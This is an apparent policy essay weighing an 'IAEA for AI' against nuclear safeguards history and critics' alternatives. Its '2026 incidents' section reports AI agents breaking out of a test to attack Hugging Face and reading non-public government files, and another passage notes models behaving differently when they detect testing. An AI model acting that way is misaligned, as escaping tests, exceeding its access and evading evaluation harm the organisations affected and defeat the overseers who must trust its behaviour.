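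A binding Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto. The Council can order sanctions, authorise force or take no action. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Akash Wasil (2024) concludes that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual governments, above all the great powers. He finds the same weakness in the body that inspects chemical weapons, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021. Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Council.

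Syria needed a permanent member of the UN Security Council to block sanctions against it, but the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists could work out when the plutonium had been separated, and the results indicated that this had happened several times. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same batch. The IAEA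 concluded that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, but could not say whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

American satellite photographs showed two places that seemed to hold the missing waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then director general, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites, and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the NPT. The treaty allows this on three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. In May, with China abstaining, the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

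North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the best evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003, claiming it owed only the one day of notice left over from 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

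Detection worked well here. Inspectors found the false declaration within months, using methods they had just begun to use, and the amount may have been tiny. Enforcement failed, but not completely, since more than 14 years passed between the first declaration and the test. The freeze accounts for much of that delay. It came from an American offer rather than the Security Council, but the offer would have been much less useful without inspectors to check that the plant stayed shut.

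An AI treaty would probably have a withdrawal clause too, since states rarely sign arms agreements without one. If it required three months' notice, about the length of the training run considered earlier, a government could give notice on the day it began a forbidden run and be out of the treaty by the time it had the model.

North Korea's programme still has no IAEA oversight. In October 2026 Grossi told the General Assembly that it was a "stark reminder of the consequences when red lines are crossed", according to Business Standard's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026).

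### Iran

Iran stayed in the treaty, at least formally. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment site there in 2002, and the agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted unusually extensive inspections and limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then enriched uranium well beyond the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

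The current breach began with uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites and that Iran never satisfactorily explained. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of Grossi's report of 13 November, gives the sequence of events:

- **12 June 2025:** the Board finds Iran in non-compliance.
- **13 June:** Israel begins attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency stops its inspections.
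- **22 June:** the United States attacks three sites. By the end of the month the agency has withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.
- **2 July:** Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replies that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.
- **9 September:** Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on how inspections should resume.
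- **20 November:** the Board passes another resolution on Iran, which declares the Cairo agreement dead the same day.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces struck nuclear sites again. By November the agency's inspectors had still not seen the sites bombed in 2025. They visited the Bushehr power station in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but Bushehr is the least worrying of Iran's main sites because nobody enriches uranium there.

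Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but by late November it had not seen the stock for 17 months. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, it believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it cannot check. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

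None of this shows that Iran has diverted the uranium. Grossi reported only that the agency could not rule it out. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred the case to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral futile in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because the two countries would probably block any Western pressure at the Council. The same procedure, under the same Statute, led to sanctions after 2006, when relations among the five permanent members were different and all five were prepared to act.

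At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's nuclear programme, said the agency could not demand to inspect sites under attack as long as it was unwilling to condemn the attacks (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026).

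Grossi had already told the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. Eslami evidently wants him to go further and condemn the American and Israeli strikes specifically. Grossi would then be denouncing the United States, the agency's largest contributor, and the Board seems unlikely to support him.

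### Did accepting inspection make Iran less safe?

North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors, built a bomb and has not been attacked. Iran was still admitting inspectors when Israel attacked it, one day after the Board's finding. Israel also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, while the reactor was under safeguards. A government deciding whether to accept inspection could reasonably conclude that the agency will not protect it and that the agency's reports may provide a pretext for war.

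Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, addresses the suspicion that agency reports led to the attacks on Iran in an interview with Grant Gevorgyan (2026), *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. One report came out on 31 May 2025, less than two weeks before Israel attacked, and another appeared around the time the 2026 war began. Rauf says observers may infer a link, but he calls this inference "not at all accurate". The evidence supports him on targeting, because Israel and the United States had watched Iran's programme for decades with their own spies and satellites and did not need inspectors to tell them where the enrichment plants were.

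But the inference can do damage even if it is wrong, because governments act on their fears. Iran did not declare its newest plant until the day before the war, and Eslami now defends building underground as protection against attack. Underground plants are harder to inspect from outside and make the other side more suspicious.

The same fear could affect an AI agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centres. A register that gave the location and capacity of every large site would help a government plan such an attack. It would add little information about the largest sites, which are hard to hide, but more about mid-sized sites and details not visible from outside, such as which building holds the model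 weights. An agreement could therefore include a promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such a promise for their nuclear facilities in 1988 and still exchange lists of them every January.

### Are safeguards "extraordinarily successful"?

In 2023, Afina and Lewis counted Iran among the cases that the IAEA had "thus far" helped to turn around. That assessment was generous even then, since Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 per cent for two years, and later events have made the assessment outdated.

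In the essay that Minval carried, LaRoche and Panda argue that pressure from the superpowers, or the cost of a bomb, often did more to stop weapons programmes than international institutions did. South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure, and Libya under American and British pressure. The expense deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb because they were determined to have it and could withstand pressure.

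That list is less damaging to the inspectors than it looks. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not have to open all their nuclear work to inspection. Of the many states that accepted comprehensive safeguards, only North Korea has gone on to build a bomb. The critics are right that inspectors rarely changed a government's mind, but inspectors did make cheating slower and riskier, and they gave Washington or Moscow something definite to press governments about. Afina and Lewis's praise is therefore fair for detection at declared sites but too generous for enforcement.

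Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, likes the idea of such an agency but draws a similar lesson in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He thinks it would need access to large data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. In his view, the IAEA largely has both and almost nobody doubts its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". An AI agency might therefore be necessary but would not be enough.

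He also thinks that chips are easier to monitor than nuclear technology, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. The comparison is uneven because it counts the suppliers of one technology and the owners of the other. His argument about what he calls the "last mile" is stronger. Inspectors can see large-scale enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspector could likewise track the ten largest data centres and still miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research down.

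Having less time to respond makes this worse. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that diplomats could react to a breach. Brundage thinks the equivalent period in AI might be months, but could also be hours or less. The procedure described above is too slow even if the period is months.

Rauf's account casts doubt on the reputation that Brundage takes for granted. He says the agency came to rely partly on intelligence from certain governments, which often asked it not to show the material to the accused state. Inspectors cannot independently verify such material, and the accused state cannot respond to it. On the Board, Western governments concentrate on what Iran withholds, while Russia and China stress what it provides. The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and gives additional money. After 2009,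 many people thought the then director general was close to Washington, and Rauf writes that such impressions are hard to dispel, "particularly when some evidence appears to support them". He adds that the agency's standing has improved considerably under Grossi.

An AI agency would probably depend even more on American and Chinese intelligence, given the difficulty of finding hidden data centres, and it would have no long record of fairness to counter suspicion. Wasil still thinks inspections are worthwhile. He expects compliance with any agreement to rise and fall, and he would judge an AI treaty by whether it gave researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems. By that standard, North Korea's 14 years count as a partial success, even though commitments under the NPT were meant to be permanent.

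### Must states agree on the danger first?

Stewart argues that states must agree on the danger before they can act collectively. LaRoche and Panda write that AI has had no moment like the bombing of Hiroshima, when fear turned into political action. They say the world cannot risk waiting for one, but that leaders will find it hard to build support while the danger remains abstract.

The nuclear record doesn't fit the simplest version of this argument well, because the first attempt at control failed even though it followed the shock of Hiroshima. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.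 Punishment for violations would be guaranteed, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect violators.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. His proposal also kept the veto. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

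The United States and the Soviet Union both knew what the bomb could do, but they disagreed about who should give up what first and whether a great power could ever be punished. The Soviet Union suspected that inspections would begin at once while the American monopoly lasted for years. China could raise a similar objection to an AI treaty that froze an American lead. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

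States accepted the IAEA in 1957 because it required much less of them than Baruch's 1946 proposal would have. The agency owned no mines, the Security Council veto survived, and governments could join without giving up anything. Röhrlich's point that states adopted the rules they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones, describes those 11 years well.

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and in 1963 President Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies, but both wanted to stop other countries, West Germany in particular, from getting the bomb. That shared interest was enough to produce the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without a worldwide consensus. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India never joined.

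So agreement on the danger was not enough, and the agreement that eventually mattered was between two rivals about third countries. It is harder to say whether agreement on the danger was necessary, because all three episodes came after Hiroshima and none shows what states would have done without the bombing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 suggests that states will sometimes renounce a weapon before a disaster, since it banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had put one there. But the treaty created no inspectorate. Letting foreigners into their laboratories is a much larger concession for states, and Stewart's argument is probably strongest when applied to inspections.

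### The incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 did not produce consensus, which suggests that warnings short of catastrophe are not enough. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. LaRoche and Panda expected such incidents to have limited political effect, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm.

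They were right about the limits, but the incidents changed what governments discuss. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age.

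Altman and Amodei both spoke at the meeting covered in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman called for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities, which is much less than the inspecting authority he proposed in 2023. Amodei's proposals were closer to safeguards. He called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating models and verifying commitments.

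When Hugging Face was attacked, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, concluded that the greatest danger was attackers having better AI than defenders. An agency that limited who could use powerful models would have to address that concern.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He wanted governments to share good practice and legislate for their own people. He said his government was already testing new models with the companies, so it evidently sees some risks, but it does not accept that a global regulator should handle them. Because this objection does not depend on how serious the danger is thought to be, Washington might still refuse even if Stewart's condition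 were met in full.

Russia also wanted each state to decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules and closer cooperation but also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" (FinanzNachrichten, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). None of these reports mentions him offering to admit inspectors. Britain and France were the permanent members that most clearly favoured international rules, and they have the least frontier AI to inspect, except perhaps for Russia.

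The United States and China did agree that week to talk to each other about AI. On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council to work toward a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also wants common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and he said people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held the makers of these technologies to account. If a multilateral framework depended on the Council for enforcement, it would need the consent of the government that had rejected such a framework two months earlier.

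## What would the critics build or borrow instead?

Most of the critics would rely on institutions that send no inspectors abroad, so Washington and Beijing would not have to admit any. Their suggestions include a scientific panel, common technical standards, approval of products before sale, and stronger national law. Other specialists would borrow particular IAEA methods, or have experts from rival countries try out inspections before anyone drafts a treaty. These ideas overlap more with the early stages of Belfield's agency than one would expect from the two sides' argument.

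### A scientific panel and a standards body

Afina and Lewis accept that AI could benefit from an international agency. They would model it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments, and build on the advisory body that Guterres announced in 2023. The agency would give governments fuller and more varied data before they negotiate, and carry out long-term research.

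A panel needs only experts and information, so it can do its work even though AI is intangible. It might also help produce the agreement about the danger that Stewart thinks must come before collective action. The UN General Assembly took a partial step in August 2025 by creating a 40-member scientific panel on AI.

The IPCC works mainly from published research, but much of the best evidence about frontier models is in their developers' test results and incident logs. A panel with no power to demand these will see only what the companies choose to release. The climate record also suggests that shared evidence alone does not restrain anyone. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990.

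Afina and Lewis suggest that an existing UN agency could take on the work, and name the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU sets technical standards, and its members regularly revise a treaty on the use of radio frequencies. Afina and Lewis think this structure could suit a technology that changes quickly.

But the radio conferences take place only every three or four years. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, a given capability would need only 1/27 as many chips by the next conference three years later. Radio rules also need little outside enforcement, because a country that ignores them suffers interference too, whereas a country that secretly trained a more powerful model than AI rules allowed might gain a great deal.

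### Approving AI as regulators approve drugs

For AI products, Afina and Lewis recommend something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers would release a product in stages, submit to thorough audits and assess both its direct and indirect effects.

This power would be stronger than any in nuclear safeguards. OpenAI wanted an authority that could restrict deployment, which the FDA does routinely and IAEA inspectors cannot do. On this point, the critics' alternative is closer than the IAEA to what OpenAI asked for. It also doesn't require anyone to define a dangerous quantity of compute, and it avoids the problem of consent because a national regulator has legal power over any company, foreign or domestic, that wants to sell in its market.

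A rule about sales does not cover systems that are still being tested, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It also does not cover a powerful model that a company or an army can use for years without selling it. Under American drug law, a company cannot give an experimental drug to volunteers until the FDA has had a chance to stop the trial. An AI regulator with the same power could stop a developer from running a new agent on machines connected to the internet. Afina and Lewis mention only release and commercialisation, so this would extend their idea.

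Published model weights are another gap, because a regulator cannot recall them as it can a drug. Tests are also less reliable for AI than for drugs, since some frontier models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Afina and Lewis also point to the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed. A company that wants to sell a modified crop in the EU must supply a method for detecting it, and the laboratory checks that the method works. Officials can then test food on sale without the company's help. An AI developer might likewise have to supply a way of recognising its model's output, though people who modify an open-weight model could probably remove any identifying mark.

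### Start with a particular danger, or at home

According to Digital Watch, Stewart wants researchers to identify specific ways AI could threaten humanity's existence before anyone devises methods of control. He wrote in 2023 that this work was under way and "must continue".

This order makes sense because different dangers call for different controls. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, a government can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers, without counting chips. Those checks would do little about an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and security at the AI laboratory matters more for that danger.

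Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do, and so what dangers it may pose, only after training it or even after releasing it. He therefore wants a compute threshold as a rough early warning, although he agrees that rules based directly on capabilities and risks would be better.

Horowitz and Kahn favour practical rules for particular sectors. Aviation regulators, for example, could judge AI in cockpits, and financial regulators could judge AI that trades shares. Harmless uses would then be less likely to fall under rules designed for weapons. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector, and sector regulators might not cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers during a test, before it has become a product in any of their sectors.

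In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed extending national regulation across borders through an International AI Organisation, modelled on the bodies that set rules for civil aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. Belfield explains that it would monitor and certify whole jurisdictions, whereas the agency he proposes would, like the IAEA, also look at individual firms and computing clusters. He considers this a difference of degree. Certifying governments should expose fewer company secrets, but a certificate would mean little if the national regulator did not know what its own companies were doing. Belfield adds that none of the three existing bodies has a nonproliferation treaty behind it.

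LaRoche and Panda think governing AI at home is the more urgent task. A legislature can require audits, incident reports and secure laboratories without a foreign government's permission, and domestic auditors are less likely to pass secrets to a rival state. This approach also fits the position the United States took at the Security Council.

Belfield also begins with national rules, so he and the critics agree on much of the first step but differ over what should follow. A government can regulate its own companies strictly without knowing whether its rival does the same, and those companies will warn that strict rules at home help competitors abroad. National law also offers foreigners little protection from a government that is itself developing AI recklessly.

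### Krawec's study of the IAEA's tools

Christina Krawec takes no side on whether there should be an IAEA for AI. She has worked at the IAEA, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Christina Krawec*, so she probably knows its methods better than most people in this debate. In her July 2026 study, she complains that people often reject the analogy by citing broad differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states. She instead examines the agency's tools one at a time.

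The IAEA reviews each state's nuclear programme roughly once a year. Its analysts combine what the state reports, what inspectors collect and other information, such as news articles or tips from other governments. Krawec listed 24 tools that they use for this and looked for an AI counterpart to each in two areas, model development and compute. She then assessed the feasibility of each tool in four ways:

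- **Technical:** how complex would it be to build?
- **Institutional:** would it need cooperation among governments, or could one party develop it alone?
- **Political:** who would be interested, willing and able to use it?
- **Temporal:** could it be ready within about a year, or would it take several years or even decades?

Krawec notes that many of the agency's tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Environmental swipes are probably the clearest example of a tool with no AI equivalent. Tools for collecting and comparing information are easier to transfer to AI. She discusses two of these in detail, along with one that starts from a physical count.

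| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Who would have to take part | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, research, company announcements and chip shipments | Independent researchers, an international organisation or a government | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Extra disclosures by developers about compute, testing and audits | Frontier developers | Medium |
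| Physical Inventory Listing | A confidential list of all the hardware at a data centre | Developers or data centre operators, and an authority that can compel them | Low |

The Open Source Information System is a database that the IAEA built for itself. Software searches the web for chosen keywords and adds new material twice a day. It labels each entry by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and an AI system predicts how relevant the entry is. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming entries, discarding them or correcting their labels.

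Krawec thinks independent researchers with enough money could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. It could include patents, conference papers and reports of safety incidents, labelled by company, model and hardware. She concedes that it would be incomplete. The original is useful partly because analysts in Vienna can compare what they find with a state's declarations and the inspectors' results. A public database would have neither unless someone supplied them, and press reports alone did not expose Iraq's programme.

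Through the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require. They can report shipping routes, trade in uranium ore concentrate, and transactions too small for the compulsory reports. They can also report monthly or quarterly where the Additional Protocol requires only annual reports.

AI developers already do something similar when they publish "system cards", documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec would like them to add known cases of misuse, participation in outside audits and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She rates the idea's feasibility as medium because companies would have to agree. Governments could encourage them by threatening legislation. The companies could also form a consortium to set disclosure standards, though she considers this less feasible than informal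 pressure. But the nuclear scheme supplements reports that states must make by law. A purely voluntary AI scheme would have no mandatory reports to supplement, and a company could leave out the most important facts.

The hardware list would include processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems as well as AI chips. It would correspond to the physical inventory that nuclear accountancy depends on. Krawec considers the idea "conceptually sound" and would keep the lists confidential to reassure companies. She rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists. Creating an IAEA for AI would remove this main obstacle, so her rating is a poor argument against creating one.

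These ratings are Krawec's own judgement. Each combines several kinds of feasibility, which another specialist might weigh differently. A highly feasible tool isn't necessarily useful for verification. The database gets the highest rating largely because it needs nobody's consent, but that also means it has no access to anything a developer wants to hide.

Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to its analysts' practice of checking each source of information against the others. She recommends doing the same for AI, using open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks such as inspections or compute monitoring. She would also start an international research programme on verification that includes the United States and China, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. The programme could develop formal standards for verifying AI development, which do not yet exist. This is a sensible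 place to begin, but someone would still have to persuade developers to allow the outside checks.

### Trying out inspections before a treaty

Panda and McKeon worry less about the technical work on AI verification than about turning it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. They want specialists to prepare now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and to assemble technical advisers. They also think the AI and nuclear communities need to talk more, and propose an "expert verification exchange". Their essay includes a precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

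The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons of TNT, but the treaty had not taken effect. Some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the power of Soviet tests from distant seismic readings, which depend partly on the local rock. The rock at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock at the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet test could seem larger than an equally powerful American one.

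The United States preferred to measure explosions from close by. Engineers lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. They could calculate the explosion's power from how quickly the cable shortened. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides also took seismic readings, which let them compare the methods.

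In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that provided for both kinds of measurement. The 1974 treaty took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so the Americans never used their new rights to measure one. The experiment helped settle a long technical dispute, but at a time when both governments wanted to settle it.

The United States and China have no AI treaty with a numerical limit, and so no dispute over how to measure one. They could still try out an inspection before either accepts a limit. The trial could use something harmless, such as an old model that one side retrains on public data in a data centre set aside for the purpose. The visitors would estimate how much computation the run used, and the hosts would check what else the visitors had learned.

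Amodo, a developer of verification technology, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* and wants more teams to build systems that can check specific claims about AI. In a smaller demonstration described by Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute showed how several organisations could inspect the same code, then run it on private data without revealing that data to one another. The participants can check beforehand what the code will keep or transmit, but they cannot control what a human inspector remembers. The demonstration supports the method, but it is weaker evidence that hostile governments could rely on it, because they would have stronger reasons to hide a flaw in the code or supply false data.

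An exchange of experts postpones the hardest political questions because it commits nobody to a limit. Some American and Chinese experts have suggested other modest steps, including a hotline for military AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there might be more room for agreement on AI's role in nuclear weapons than on other AI questions.

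### Belfield's case for building the agency anyway

Belfield answers three main criticisms of an IAEA for AI: that states do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. He wrote his defence in September 2024, before several of the political changes that now make his plan harder to carry out.

On the first criticism, Belfield saw "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the most important states that frontier AI could threaten national security. He admitted that scientists had not reached a consensus and that they knew less about future models than about current ones. He proposes that government institutes test each new generation of models, for example to see how much it helps a malicious user develop a biological or cyber weapon. States would then have evidence to discuss rather than speculation. Stewart also wants evidence about specific dangers, but he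 would wait for it before designing controls, whereas Belfield would let the institution grow while it gathers the evidence.

In reply to the second criticism, he accepts that a finished model may be intangible software, but compares training it to enriching uranium in centrifuges, an expensive physical process that an outsider can monitor. This answers Afina and Lewis's objection for large new training runs, but not for copied models or for runs that no longer need many chips.

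In a 2023 article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Mike Watson called the IAEA a model that had "already failed". Belfield replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. He does not include among these successes making violators comply, where the agency has done worst, so much of his answer holds despite Iran's case.

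Belfield thinks the agency could start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. His plan has five phases:

1. Government institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data, staff and testing methods through an international network.
3. Governments use regular AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards, perhaps with a permanent secretariat.
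4. Monitors begin with simple checks, such as whether companies have published the documents they promised, then try remote monitoring by cryptographic methods.
5. Auditors make trial visits to data centres.

Inspectors enter data centres only in the fifth phase. The earlier phases include many of the measures the critics recommend, such as product testing, common standards and scientific reports for governments. Afina and Lewis could support much of this without accepting that it should lead to an IAEA for AI.

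Belfield's expectation that each stage will create pressure for the next is harder to accept. He argues that governments will want to close loopholes and stop other countries from undercutting them. But one foundation of his plan was the 2023 US executive order, which the United States has since revoked. His network of testing institutes included ten countries and the EU but not China, though China had taken part in the wider summits. Governments can also loosen their rules, and American companies that face fewer rules at home may lobby against new ones from abroad.

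### Would a body without inspectors be enough?

What the critics would build or borrow depends on which aim matters most. People have proposed an IAEA for AI to understand the danger, to hold back unsafe systems and to make sure a rival is keeping its promises. The table compares how far each alternative could serve these aims.

| Alternative | Understand what AI can do | Hold back an unsafe system | Reassure a rival about secret training |
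|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yes, if companies share their evidence | No | No |
| International standards body | Partly, through common tests | Only where national law adopts the standards | No |
| Drug-style approval | Yes, for products that regulators can test | Yes, before sale in that country | No |
| Broader national regulation | Yes, with legal access to companies | Yes, within that country | Only if the rival trusts the regulator |
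| Certification of governments | Partly | Yes, through national regulators | Partly, if the certificates are reliable |
| Public database and voluntary reports | Partly | No | A little, for large visible sites |
| Expert exchange | Partly, by improving tests | No | Not directly, but it could develop ways to do so |

A panel with good access to companies might serve the first aim better than an inspectorate that only counted chips. For the second, a national regulator can order a company to stop, so a government mainly worried about unsafe products at home has little reason to wait for an international agency.

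Unlike the first two, the third aim requires a government to judge another country's conduct without relying on that country's word. Satellites and remote monitoring may reduce the number of visits, but somebody still has to check the evidence. Rost warns that without an equivalent of physical verification, an IAEA for AI would copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation", meaning its independent way of knowing whether states are telling the truth. A scientific panel avoids this problem only because nobody expects it to verify an agreement.

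One agency need not serve all three aims. Ansari describes a proposal for four kinds of international institution: a scientific panel, a body for standards and monitoring, a programme to share access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. The last would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Separate institutions would let states that refuse inspections still share research, and would keep the people who check AI from also having to promote it.

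Some researchers cited by Ansari look to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, rather than the IAEA, as a precedent for inspections. Its controls on the ingredients of weapons resemble proposed controls on compute, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention also imposes the same basic obligations on the United States and China as on its other members, which makes the convention a better legal precedent than the NPT for inspecting the two leading AI powers. Members can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.
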